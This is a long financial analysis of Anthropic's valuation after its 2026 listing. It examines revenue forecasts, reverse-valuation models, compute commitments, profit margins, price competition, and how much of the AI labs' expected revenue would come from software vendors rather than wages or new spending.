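New Constructs got to $3.6 trillion of annual revenue in 2035 by assuming that Anthropic's revenue would grow 1,000% in 2026, 100% in 2027 and 56% a year from 2028 to 2035. Anthropic is about to achieve the 2026 growth. It needs roughly $51 billion, eleven times its 2025 revenue, and took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so its fourth quarter has to be only slightly better than its third. The growth after 2027 looks much harder to achieve, because 56% a year for eight years would multiply revenue by 35.

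New Constructs' best-known estimate of Anthropic's value, $144 billion, is also its lowest. In that scenario, growth slows to 20% a year from 2028, the margin rises to 20% over ten years, and Anthropic earns $89 billion after tax in 2035, as much as Meta earned over the past year. The estimate is less than twice that 2035 profit. If investors valued Anthropic at 25 times its 2035 profit and required a 10% annual return, the company would be worth about $940 billion today.

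Low revenue can't explain a gap this large, so it must come from heavy losses and investment before 2035, little growth afterward, or both. New Constructs' middle case has revenue growing 36% a year from 2028 instead of 20%, and values Anthropic at $1.1 trillion. Its 2035 revenue is 2.7 times that of the 20% case, but its valuation is almost eight times as high. When a model subtracts large costs from large revenues, a moderate change in growth can turn a very poor result into a good one, so the lowest valuation is weak evidence of what is likely.

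### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The bankers who priced Anthropic's listing applied a revenue multiple to the company's 2028 forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion, rather than looking as far ahead as 2036 (Wang, 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). Using revenue two years ahead is unusual. But profits were not a useful basis for the valuation because Anthropic was spending so much on computing, research and hiring, and its current revenue would soon be out of date.

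At $2 trillion, investors would pay about ten times the revenue forecast for 2028, and at $1.5 trillion a little under eight times. The companies the bankers considered for comparison were valued on expected 2026 revenue, with Palantir selling for 53 times that figure and SpaceX and Cloudflare for 41.6 times. If Anthropic takes in about $53 billion in 2026, $1.5 trillion is 28 times its revenue for that year. That is still lower than the other companies' multiples, but the gap is much smaller than when Anthropic is valued on its 2028 forecast.

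Damodaran calls this pricing, as opposed to valuing. A multiple shows what investors pay for similar companies, so if they are paying too much for Palantir, applying its multiple to Anthropic will overprice Anthropic too.

Anthropic's forecast of $195 billion in revenue for 2028 is more useful as a checkpoint. Steady growth of 25% a year would justify $83 a share in the basic reverse valuation, but it would bring revenue to only about $106 billion in 2028. If Anthropic reaches $195 billion instead, growth of 16% a year over the following eight years would be enough. The listing price therefore looks fairly modest to anyone who believes the forecast. However, Anthropic made the forecast when it was about to sell shares and before its growth slowed in the third quarter.

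Cape Fear Advisors tested how much difference one year makes. It projected Anthropic's revenue over the next year using eight growth rates from the company's short history, and even the slowest gives $193 billion. It also projected revenue assuming the third quarter's slowdown continues. Quarterly growth had fallen by about two thirds, from 144% to 47%. If it keeps falling by two thirds each quarter, to about 15%, then 5% and so on, revenue over the next four quarters adds up to just $82 billion.

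It then assumed revenue would grow for ten years at Alphabet's fastest ten-year pace since Alphabet's revenue was about that size, and applied Alphabet's and Meta's revenue multiples.

| Revenue next year | Implied revenue ten years later | Yearly return for a buyer at $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $82 billion | about $370 billion | 2.2% to 4.5% |
| $193 billion | about $875 billion | 11.4% to 13.9% |

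A US government bond pays about 5% a year, so in the slow case the buyer would earn more from the bond. Even if Anthropic then grew as fast as Amazon did in its best decade, the fastest on record, the buyer would earn only 6.4% to 8.8% a year. A buyer at $1.5 trillion earns about three percentage points more a year in every case, because they pay a quarter less for the same future results.

These results differ from the reverse valuation mainly in the growth they assume. A multiple of 25 on a 25% margin equals 6.25 times revenue, slightly below the 6.7 to 8.4 times that Cape Fear Advisors used, and starting revenue is about the same in both. The valuation therefore depends almost entirely on whether next year's revenue is $82 billion or $193 billion, and Anthropic's revenue history is too short to settle which is right.

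The $82 billion estimate already looks too low. It implies revenue of less than $20 billion in the December quarter, or about $78 billion annualized, but Anthropic's run rate was about $80 billion by the end of October, two months before the quarter's end. The $193 billion estimate may be too high because it assumes that growth returns to its pre-slowdown rates. An estimate between the two fits the latest figures best, though a large price cut by a rival or a popular new model could change it substantially in either direction.

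Past forecasts have not held up well. In January the investment firm Coatue, which is now helping to lead OpenAI's funding round, expected Anthropic to take in $18 billion in 2026 and to be worth $1.995 trillion in 2030 (Newcomer, *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*, 2026). Anthropic passed that revenue early in the third quarter. Its fully diluted value first passed $1.995 trillion on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, about four years early. *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (ABC Bourse, 2026) put the company at nearly $2.2 trillion during trading on 3 December. Even an enthusiastic investor's forecast was much too low, which is a reason to distrust low forecasts as well as high ones.

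### Can these models tell investors anything?

Phalippou, who has written a book on valuing private companies, thinks such calculations are close to worthless for a company like Anthropic. He argues that even with perfect arithmetic, the answer depends on inputs that nobody knows. An analyst can make a reasonable forecast for a mature electricity company, but Anthropic's main product did not exist in its present form a few years ago, and the leading lab can change within months. He accepts that Anthropic might earn enough to justify $1.4 trillion or more, but asks what evidence would let anyone attach meaningful probabilities to such outcomes.

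The wide spread between estimates gives him some support. New Constructs and Damodaran published theirs within a month of each other, and one is ten times the other. Damodaran's own range for revenue in 2036 runs from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. Anyone who chooses the inputs can get almost any price, including the one bankers have already suggested.

His objection is strongest against a single number offered as the true value, such as $1.48 trillion or $144 billion. A reverse valuation instead estimates the revenue a buyer is relying on, without predicting that the company will reach it. A buyer at $83 who wants 10% a year is relying on about $623 billion, and can compare that figure with the size of the market, the company's forecast for 2028 and each quarter's results. The method's weak point is its assumption about the price investors will pay for profits in 2036. Nobody can observe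 that price now, and it can change the answer by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Phalippou defends much the same calculation in private equity, where a buyer writes a business plan, sets a target return and works out the highest price consistent with both. A buyer of Anthropic who expects $400 billion of revenue in 2036, a 25% margin and a multiple of 25, and who wants a return of 10% a year, should pay no more than about $960 billion. That is $53 a share, less than half the price on 3 December and almost exactly what private investors paid in May.

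## Would the labs keep enough of the revenue as profit?

At present margins, the labs would not keep enough. In the September quarter, Anthropic paid 58 cents of each dollar of revenue for computing and kept about 15 cents before stock-based pay and donations. The reverse valuation at $83 a share assumed a profit of 25 cents per dollar after all costs. Anthropic could reach that if its sales grow faster than its computing bill. But it has committed to spend about $901 billion, while AI prices are falling and most of its customers can leave at short notice.

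### Where a customer's dollar goes

A company that pays Sierra $1 for AI customer service saves about $3, because a human agent would have cost about $4 by Sierra's own benchmark. The table shows where that dollar goes, assuming Sierra pays a fifth of it to a lab.

| Company | Receives | Keeps as operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Application company | $1.00 | Part of the 80 cents left after paying the lab |
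| Lab | 20 cents | 3 cents |
| Cloud provider | 11.6 cents | 4.3 cents |
| Makers of chips and other equipment | 5.8 cents | 3.6 cents |

The lab's figures are based on Anthropic's September results, which *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) took from the updated filing. For the cloud provider, the table uses the 37% operating margin Amazon reported for its cloud business in 2024, and for equipment makers, the 62% Nvidia reported for the year to January 2025. The table also assumes that equipment makes up 80% of the cloud provider's costs, which is roughly its share of the cost of a data centre according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

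On these assumptions, the customer gains far more than any seller, and the lab earns less than its suppliers. If the customer buys directly from the lab, the amounts in the last three rows are five times as large, so the lab keeps 15 cents, the cloud provider 21 cents and the equipment makers 18 cents.

The split among suppliers is approximate. A buyer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated prices that leave Amazon less than its usual margin. Google and Amazon also design some of the chips that Anthropic uses, so they keep part of the equipment profit. They earn commissions as well when they sell Claude through their platforms. A 20% commission on nearly half of Anthropic's sales would give them another 10 cents of each dollar that Anthropic records as revenue. Anthropic spends much less on staff. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports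 that staff cost $1.7 billion in the September quarter, of which $1.1 billion was stock-based pay. The cash part was under four cents of each revenue dollar.

OpenAI made a loss in 2025, with costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found in OpenAI's accounts that nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone exceeded its revenue.

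### Why Anthropic's margin is 85%, 42%, 15% or negative

*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) uses the most flattering figure, an 85% margin that leaves out the cost of developing the models. That figure matches Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion and serving customers cost $2.4 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

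Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on that development. It spent $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of the year, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. That leaves about $8.9 billion for the first half, of which at most $2.4 billion went to serving customers. The other $6.5 billion or more, about 40 cents of each revenue dollar, paid mainly for research and training.

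After paying for all its computing, Anthropic had 52 cents of each dollar of revenue left in the June quarter and 42 cents in the September quarter. Before the filing, PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes had estimated its gross margin at 44% and told Morningstar that Anthropic needed something like 70% to survive its commitments. The 85% figure doesn't show that Anthropic has reached 70% by his measure, because his estimate tried to include every cost he could identify.

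Anthropic's margin was 15% after the remaining cash costs. Counting stock-based pay as a cost, as shareholders should because it dilutes their stake, lowers the margin to about 8%. The official operating loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. An after-tax margin of 25% would require about 33% before tax, so Anthropic's margin, with stock-based pay included, would have to quadruple.

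### Falling prices and growing volume

Anthropic told investors that each new release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. To keep revenue level after a price cut, a lab needs:

**extra volume needed = 1 / (1 − price cut) − 1**

| Price change | Extra volume needed |
|---|---|
| 13.6% cut | 16% |
| 25% cut | 33% |
| 45% cut | 82% |
| 13-fold fall | 1,200% |

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls each year. The last row uses that estimate. Four Claude releases in a year that each cut costs by 45% would reduce them 11-fold in total, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Four cuts of 25% would reduce them only threefold.

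A lab doesn't need 13 times the volume every year to keep its revenue, though. Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of ability, and many customers move on to harder tasks and more expensive models. Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and Opus 5.5 costs only 20% less per token. Since the cost of a task fell by about 40%, the newer model presumably uses about 25% fewer tokens for the same work. Using fewer tokens lowers Anthropic's computing costs as well as the customer's bill, so it hurts the lab's margin less than a price cut of the same size.

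In data from Vercel, which gives software developers access to Claude, the average price per token fell by 13.6% in July 2026, while the number of tokens rose by 59% and spending rose by 37%. Volume grew nearly four times as much as needed to offset the lower price. But usage might have grown almost as fast without lower prices, and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Rolfes, who cited the data, concluded that falling prices should leave Anthropic's revenue level or higher because the company captures all of the extra spending, though it does so only if those customers stay with Claude.

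Armstrong describes Anthropic's task as growing volume faster than it cuts prices, forever, while its costs are fixed years ahead. That description is about right for the next few years, but "forever" is too strong, because competition would eventually slow if developers ran out of cheap improvements.

### Models sell for only a few months

Models more than six months old bring in less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue. Armstrong compares the business to a film studio, which is only as good as its next release, and puts a model's half-life at six months. A simple calculation supports his estimate. Assuming steady model releases and revenue growth of 47% a quarter, models more than six months old would earn less than 20% of revenue if each model's sales halved about every five months.

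The shorter the time a model sells for, the faster a lab must bring in revenue to recover its research costs. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and 15 cents of each dollar of sales goes to serving it. The lab needs about $3.5 billion in sales to break even. That is $1.8 billion a year if the model sells for two years. If it sells for only six months, the lab needs sales at a rate of $7 billion a year, and then has to recover the cost of the next model just as quickly.

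A lab therefore can't stop research and live on its 85% margin. If Anthropic released nothing new and its sales halved every five months, $68 billion of yearly revenue would shrink to about $13 billion within a year. This calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because most customers who leave an old Claude model probably move to a newer one. Anthropic keeps that revenue, but only by paying to develop the newer model.

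Research could still take a smaller share of revenue as a lab grows, since a model costs the same to develop whether it has one million users or ten million. Anthropic benefited from this in the year to September, when its revenue rose about twelvefold and its computing costs rose less than fivefold. But labs keep training larger models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's computing bill is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and now spends that much in about four days.

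AI that does more of the research could lower the cost of each new model. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns investors that future models may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. If rivals' research speeds up as well, each model will have even less time to earn back its cost. Armstrong expects that time to shorten, and Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that Anthropic thinks it will lose to rivals unless it automates its research.

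### Adding up the compute commitments

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion because they come from different versions of the filing and include different contracts.

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Six suppliers |
| About $800 billion | Readers' sums from the October filing | Cloud purchases and leases |
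| $895.4 billion | 2 November filing | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November filing | The same, updated |

The Reuters report *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, carried by KSL, lists the amounts in the draft: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for chip leases connected with Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and just over $20 billion for AMD. 金融界's *算力缺口倒逼 7500 亿美元豪赌* (2026) reports up to $86 billion more for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, which takes the total past $600 billion.

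The October filing left the total blank, so readers calculated their own. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz's total was roughly $800 billion. One way to reach it is to add the $475 billion of cloud purchases that Kahn counted to the $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), which gives $796 billion.

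Several contracts also grew after the draft. Google's rose to $121.3 billion, Microsoft's to $44.9 billion, and the one with xAI's owner, SpaceX, to as much as $120.5 billion. Adding these increases and the two smaller cloud companies brings the original list to about $664 billion. Most of the remaining roughly $230 billion is probably data-centre leases and other contracts not on the list.

Some of the $901 billion is uncertain. About $214 billion of the 2 November total is subject to conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or to cancellation rights. Lambda's contract, for example, shrinks by $34.9 billion if the company doesn't secure a lease on its building. But Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion for computing capacity, even if it doesn't use it. It pays only as they deliver the capacity (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks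 in $276B for three clouds*).

The payments also stretch over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, payments average about $117 billion a year until 2031. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending, which is consistent with this schedule. If computing took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, as in the June quarter, payments of $117 billion would require revenue of about $244 billion.

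Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. If its computing payments are spread evenly, they would take about 60 cents of each revenue dollar that year, slightly more than computing takes now. Anthropic could therefore meet its forecast without improving its margin. The margin would be higher if the payments start low and rise later, and lower if the company signs more computing contracts.

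### What fixed payments do to shareholders

Suppose a lab expects $100 billion in revenue and has committed to pay $50 billion for computing. Its other costs are 25 cents per dollar of revenue.

| Revenue | Profit with fixed computing payments | Profit if computing costs followed sales |
|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| $100 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| $80 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
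| $60 billion | −$5 billion | $15 billion |

With fixed payments, a 20% shortfall in revenue reduces profit by 60%. If investors pay 25 times profit, the lab's value falls from $625 billion to $250 billion.

The gains in the table may be hard to get, because a lab whose data centres are already full can't serve 20% more demand without renting more computing. If renting it at short notice costs $15 billion, revenue of $120 billion yields a profit of $25 billion, the same as before demand rose. Something like this happened to Anthropic in the September quarter, when it bought $5 billion of computing, about half its total, under short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones.

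Anthropic has some protection against a shortfall. It has raised enough cash to cover more than two years of the scheduled payments. Either side can end the SpaceX contracts, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults, though this protects the banks that finance the chips more than it protects Anthropic's shareholders. Anthropic is also offering customers lower prices for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, according to Kahn. But at the end of September, it had $65 of commitments for each $1 of contracted revenue.

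Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, which means the company sees roughly a one in ten chance of even lower growth. Anthropic's revenue this year was far above most forecasts, but the company has also signed most of its computing commitments since then.

Suppliers could fail as well. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. But Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres. As the head of SpaceX, he benefits if smaller competitors can't borrow. If he is right, Anthropic would owe less than $901 billion, but it would also have less computing to sell and would need the expensive short-term contracts for longer.

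### Cheap models, scarce chips

Companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download, compete mainly on price. Armstrong writes that Anthropic's Fable faced serious competition from open-weight models and OpenAI for the first time this summer. Yicai reported that OpenAI had halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. Customers can often switch models by changing a few settings in their programs, although they also have to test whether the new model does their work as well as the old one.

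The labs' best reply is that customers pay more for the best model. Suppose an open-weight model does a programming task for $0.50 and Claude does it for $5, but Claude's version saves an engineer six minutes of corrections. At $100 an hour, that saves $10, so Claude is the better buy. Revenue from new models supports this, since customers mostly buy them even though older ones are cheaper. But when the cheap model also gets the task right, the customer has no reason to pay the extra $4.50 for Claude. Labs should therefore earn the highest margins on work that only the newest models can do, and thin margins on routine work such as data entry, where cheap models are already good enough and their output is easy to check.

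Their second reply is that computing is scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Open-weight models need chips too, so a shortage raises their price. In a podcast interview, *Dylan Patel* (2026), Patel goes further. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid everyone and will control most of the world's usable computing within a few years.

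But a lab that outbids everyone for chips doesn't necessarily keep the profit. Suppose an hour on a chip earns Anthropic $3.40, OpenAI $3.30 and a company hosting open-weight models $2.00. If the two labs leave some chips for the hosting company, the price is about $2.00 and Anthropic keeps about $1.40. If the labs want every chip, they bid against each other until the price is close to $3.30, and Anthropic keeps about 10 cents. The rest goes to the cloud providers and chipmakers, so scarcity helps the labs most when one of them earns much more per chip than the others.

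The shortage also gives suppliers power over the labs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft themselves develop competing models, and Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted by Forlini). SpaceX took in about $5.0 billion from an unnamed customer in the September quarter, as much as Anthropic spent on short-term computing. Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. To reduce this dependence, Anthropic has built software that moves work between different makers' chips and has begun leasing dedicated data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct.

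The third reply is that margins are rising. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the June quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the September quarter. Anthropic blames the fall on the expensive short-term contracts, and TechCrunch, cited by Dina, said it was probably temporary, which is plausible. If Anthropic could replace the $5 billion of short-term computing with long-term contracts that cost a third less, computing would again cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the June quarter. With other costs at their September level, its adjusted margin would then be about 25%, before tax and stock-based pay.

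The chip shortage may end before long-term capacity comes online. The fixed prices that save Anthropic money while chips are scarce would then put it at a disadvantage, because a rival that had waited could rent the same computing for less and charge less for its models.

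## How much of the labs' valuations rests on software and services revenue?

Anthropic and OpenAI together need about $1.1 trillion of yearly revenue in 2036 to justify the valuations investors recently paid or discussed. Between about an eighth and half of that could come from software and services firms' revenue, and the rest from money now spent on wages and from new spending. Share prices in 2026 fit the lower end of that range better, but they are weak evidence, partly because AI shares can rise for reasons unrelated to where the labs' revenue will come from.

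### The required revenue compared with existing budgets

The simple reverse valuation implies that Anthropic needs $623 billion in annual revenue to justify its listing price of $83 a share, and that OpenAI needs $519 billion to justify its target valuation of $1.25 trillion. The total is $1.14 trillion, almost ten times the roughly $118 billion a year they take in now. At Anthropic's closing price on 3 December, the total would be $1.42 trillion.

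The table compares the $1.14 trillion with budgets in 2036. It assumes that spending on software and IT services doubles in ten years (about 7% growth a year) and that pay grows 4% a year. No agreed figure exists for all office pay, so the last row assumes it is a third of the roughly $60 trillion that workers earn worldwide.

| Budget | 2026 | 2036 | Labs' required revenue as a share of 2036 budget |
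|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $1.4 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 41% |
| Software and IT services | $3.3 trillion | $6.6 trillion | 17% |
| Pay in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources | $2.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion | 34% |
| All office pay (assumed) | $20 trillion | $29.6 trillion | 4% |

The software share falls to 31% if software spending grows 10% a year and rises to 50% if it grows 5%.

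The 4% in the last row understates the share of pay that AI would have to replace, because a lab usually collects much less than a dollar for each dollar of pay it replaces. At the 25 cents that Sierra charges, earning $1.14 trillion of revenue would mean replacing about $4.6 trillion of pay, or 15% of the total. At the three cents in the freelance data, it would mean replacing $38 trillion, more than all the office pay in the table.

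Other companies sell AI too. *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) puts all revenue from AI products and services at about $250 billion a year, and the two labs' run rates make up roughly half of that. If the labs still have half in 2036, customers will have to spend about $2.3 trillion a year on AI products for the labs to earn the revenue their valuations require. That equals about 81% of the projected software budget. As Roger Montgomery explains, Damodaran uses the term "Big Market Delusion" for investors pricing each company as if it will win customers that its rivals are also counting on. Adding the two labs' requirements together is one way to check for this. The sum is valid even if investors expect one lab to beat the other, because the winner then has to make up for the loser's shortfall.

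Investors who require a 12% return and expect growth of only 3% a year after 2030 need the revenue sooner. On those assumptions, PitchBook calculated in June that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue by 2030. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, the same method implies that a single lab would need roughly $540 billion to $700 billion, equal to 12% to 16% of world spending on software and IT services in 2030.

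### Three ways to reach $1.14 trillion

The next table divides the required revenue in three different ways. It assumes that labs collect 25 cents for each dollar that vendors or workers lose. Vendors here are software and IT service firms, which would grow about 7% a year without AI.

| Main source | Absorbed from vendors | Replacing wages | New spending | Vendors' yearly growth | Fall in vendors' value |
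|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | $600 billion | $300 billion | $240 billion | 2.4% | 31% |
| Wages | $200 billion | $700 billion | $240 billion | 5.8% | 10% |
| New work | $150 billion | $250 billion | $740 billion | 6.2% | 8% |

If the revenue comes mainly from software and services, vendors lose $2.4 trillion of the $6.6 trillion they would have received in 2036. They still grow, because their market would otherwise have doubled. If it comes mainly from wages, labs replace $2.8 trillion of pay, about 9% of all office pay. If it comes mainly from new work, customers have to spend $740 billion a year beyond their present budgets, which they will do only if AI brings them extra sales or profit.

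The last column shows how each outcome should affect share prices if investors fully expect it. The calculation uses the software firm that sells for 25 times its cash flow. It assumes that the firm's growth is reduced for ten years by as much as vendors' growth falls, then returns to 5% a year, and that profit falls in line with revenue.

Software shares fell 26% between late January and April, close to the 31% fall expected if the labs got most of their revenue from vendors. By late November the sector was only slightly down for the year, which fits the other two outcomes better. Large-scale absorption is still possible, though. If labs collected 50 cents for each dollar that vendors lost, the same $600 billion would reduce vendors' value by only about 15%, and higher earnings forecasts could offset a fall of that size.

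Anthropic's revenue so far looks like a mix of the wage and new-work outcomes. Much of it seems to come from technology companies' engineering budgets, while the large software vendors have kept growing. This pattern could change as the labs sell more to other office workers, because AI needs less help from existing software for programming than for any other work.

### Do the labs gain value when software firms lose it?

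If all of the labs' future revenue were taken from software firms, news that raised the value of one group should lower the value of the other. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

| Period in 2026 | Software shares | Lab valuations |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | Fell 26% | Rose, with OpenAI reaching $852 billion in March |
| July to September | Biggest quarterly gain since 2020 | Rose, with Anthropic's reported target reaching $2 trillion |
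| November, before the listing | Held up while chip shares fell | Fell, with Anthropic's target down to $1.4 trillion at most |

Software shares and lab valuations clearly moved in opposite directions only in the first period. In the summer, investors became more optimistic about both software and Anthropic. In November, software shares should have gained from the lower target, but they only did better than chip shares. Three periods are also too few to prove much. Even if software shares and lab valuations were unrelated, there would be a seven-in-eight chance that they moved in opposite directions in at least one of the three.

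The two labs were worth about $2.75 trillion together at Anthropic's listing price and OpenAI's target. In the earlier example of a cancelled $100 subscription, the vendor's shareholders lost five times what the AI seller's shareholders gained. A transfer of revenue large enough to explain the labs' valuations should therefore have cost software shareholders several trillion dollars. Software shares did lose about $2 trillion in value early in the year, but they recovered most of it and were nearly flat for the year.

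This is decent evidence that software is not the main source of the labs' expected revenue. It is not evidence about how much of that revenue would come from money now spent on wages, because payrolls aren't traded on the stock market. If a bank replaces half its clerks with Claude, investors who expect this will bid up both Anthropic and the bank.

Trading itself can also move chip and software shares in opposite directions. Herbert reports that hedge funds' favourite bet earlier in the year was to hold more chip shares than the market average and fewer software shares. Funds that make this bet push chip shares up and software shares down, and funds that end it do the reverse, even if no customer has changed its plans. Kristina Hooper of the fund manager Man Group described 2026 to Herbert as a guessing game in which investors had made hasty judgements. She thinks investors don't yet know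 who will win and lose from AI.

### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Investors have priced Anthropic every day since 19 November, and on several days its price moved differently from the rest of the AI sector.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that Anthropic closed its first day of trading 17% above its listing price while US share indexes hit seven-month lows. The next day it fell along with other AI shares, and the Nasdaq lost 1,261 points, according to Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*. On 23 November Nvidia brought back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and shares in companies that build AI infrastructure surged. Anthropic fell, and the explanations offered don't involve software customers. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, connects the fall with the company's governance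 and the supply of its shares. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, adds rising government bond yields and the gap between the company's valuation and its profits.

The share moves on 30 November look more like absorption. Anthropic gained 15.7%, the most of the 380 shares that 24/7 Wall St. follows. Box (document storage, down 5.6%), Asana (work management, down 4.8%), Autodesk (design software, down 4.2%) and DocuSign (electronic signatures, down 4.0%) were among the day's biggest losers. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which sell network and security products that AI agents also need, rose by more than 10%. This pattern fits the idea that AI will take revenue from programs people use directly and bring more to the systems underneath them.

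But a list of the day's biggest movers leaves out every software company that moved less, and a fall of 4% or 5% is common after ordinary company news. The shareholders of those four companies also lost far less than the roughly $190 billion in value that Anthropic's outstanding shares gained that day.

Technology shares fell on 4 December because OpenAI's latest revenue figures had revived worries about demand for AI, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. Investors sold technology shares in general, although weak sales at OpenAI would be good news for software vendors if the labs and vendors were competing for a fixed amount of money.

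Anthropic had ten closing prices between 19 November and 3 December, which give nine daily changes. Correlation measures how closely two prices move together, from 1 (always together) to −1 (always opposite). With nine observations, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.67, in either direction, one time in 20. A negative correlation between Anthropic and software shares would have to be stronger than about −0.67 to stand out from chance by that standard, so even a fairly strong real relationship could easily go undetected.

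### The reasons investors give for the price

Some of the optimism is about software. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Anthropic's bills still made up less than 0.1% of these companies' costs in the third quarter, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The analyst Ben Bajarin said "We are so early", comparing Anthropic's position with the almost $1.5 trillion that businesses spend on software each year.

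To reach $623 billion, Anthropic needs about nine times its present revenue. If these large customers spent nine times as much, that would still be less than 0.9% of their expenses. That share looks small because expenses include everything a company pays for, even raw materials and buildings. A company with $100 million of sales and $90 million of expenses would pay up to $810,000, or about 8% of its $10 million profit. It would want at least that much in savings or extra sales, and Bajarin's argument doesn't show where they would come from.

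The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that the prospectus also attributes growth partly to products for healthcare, financial services and law. These products are the most likely to take revenue from specialised software vendors and service firms.

A broader reason for the labs' valuations is that AI could replace labour in general, which is what the reported $30 trillion market measures. Replacing a tenth of a manager's work may take no revenue from any software or services firm. Damodaran's own valuation covers all of these possibilities. JRJ quotes him as saying that it depends on how large the market for AI products and services becomes and how much of it Anthropic wins.

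The prospectus also describes ambitions beyond office work, including a vision to "bring forth an age of miracles". Armstrong begins his analysis with its promise to cure cancer, which he says sounds ridiculous, and then explains why investors might take it seriously. Scientific discoveries could greatly benefit patients and still bring in modest revenue. If Claude helped to invent drugs that each had sales of $10 billion a year, and Anthropic received a 10% royalty, it would take 114 of them to supply a tenth of the revenue that the two labs need in 2036. Anthropic would earn more by developing drugs itself, but it would then have to pay for clinical trials. Its accounts divide revenue only into usage and subscriptions, so they don't show how much has come from research so far.

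The most ambitious reason is that AI systems could develop their own successors. Mowshowitz reads this "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan. It could make one lab's models so much better that customers buy little else, or it could be a cost that every lab has to bear to keep up, but it would not be a separate source of revenue. Some investors clearly pay for possibilities like this without waiting for sales. PitchBook's comparison of AI companies includes SSI, a lab valued at $32 billion with no revenue.

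A small chance of enormous success can account for a large part of a company's valuation. Suppose investors give Anthropic a 10% chance of becoming worth $5 trillion in today's money through science or self-improving AI. That chance accounts for $500 billion of a $1.5 trillion valuation. The company's value then has to average $1.1 trillion across the other 90% of outcomes, which lowers the revenue required in those outcomes from $623 billion to about $460 billion. Investors who believe this need much less software and services revenue to justify the valuation, but nobody can tell from the share price how many investors believe it.

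### Multiples, scarce shares and suppliers

Many investors may not have asked where the revenue will come from. In October Damodaran argued that investors would price both labs' share offerings on "buzzy metrics" such as run rates, rather than on the cash the companies will generate. Anthropic's valuation fits this fairly well. Its run rate rose by 70% between May and November, but the valuation stayed at a similar multiple of it, about 20 times in May and 19 times in November at the listing price.

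An estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue this year came from customers who broke its rules, and applying a multiple to total revenue counts that money the same as the rest. If their share was the same in May, these customers accounted for about $50 billion to $70 billion of Anthropic's valuation at a multiple of 20. Anthropic cut many of them off a few months later.

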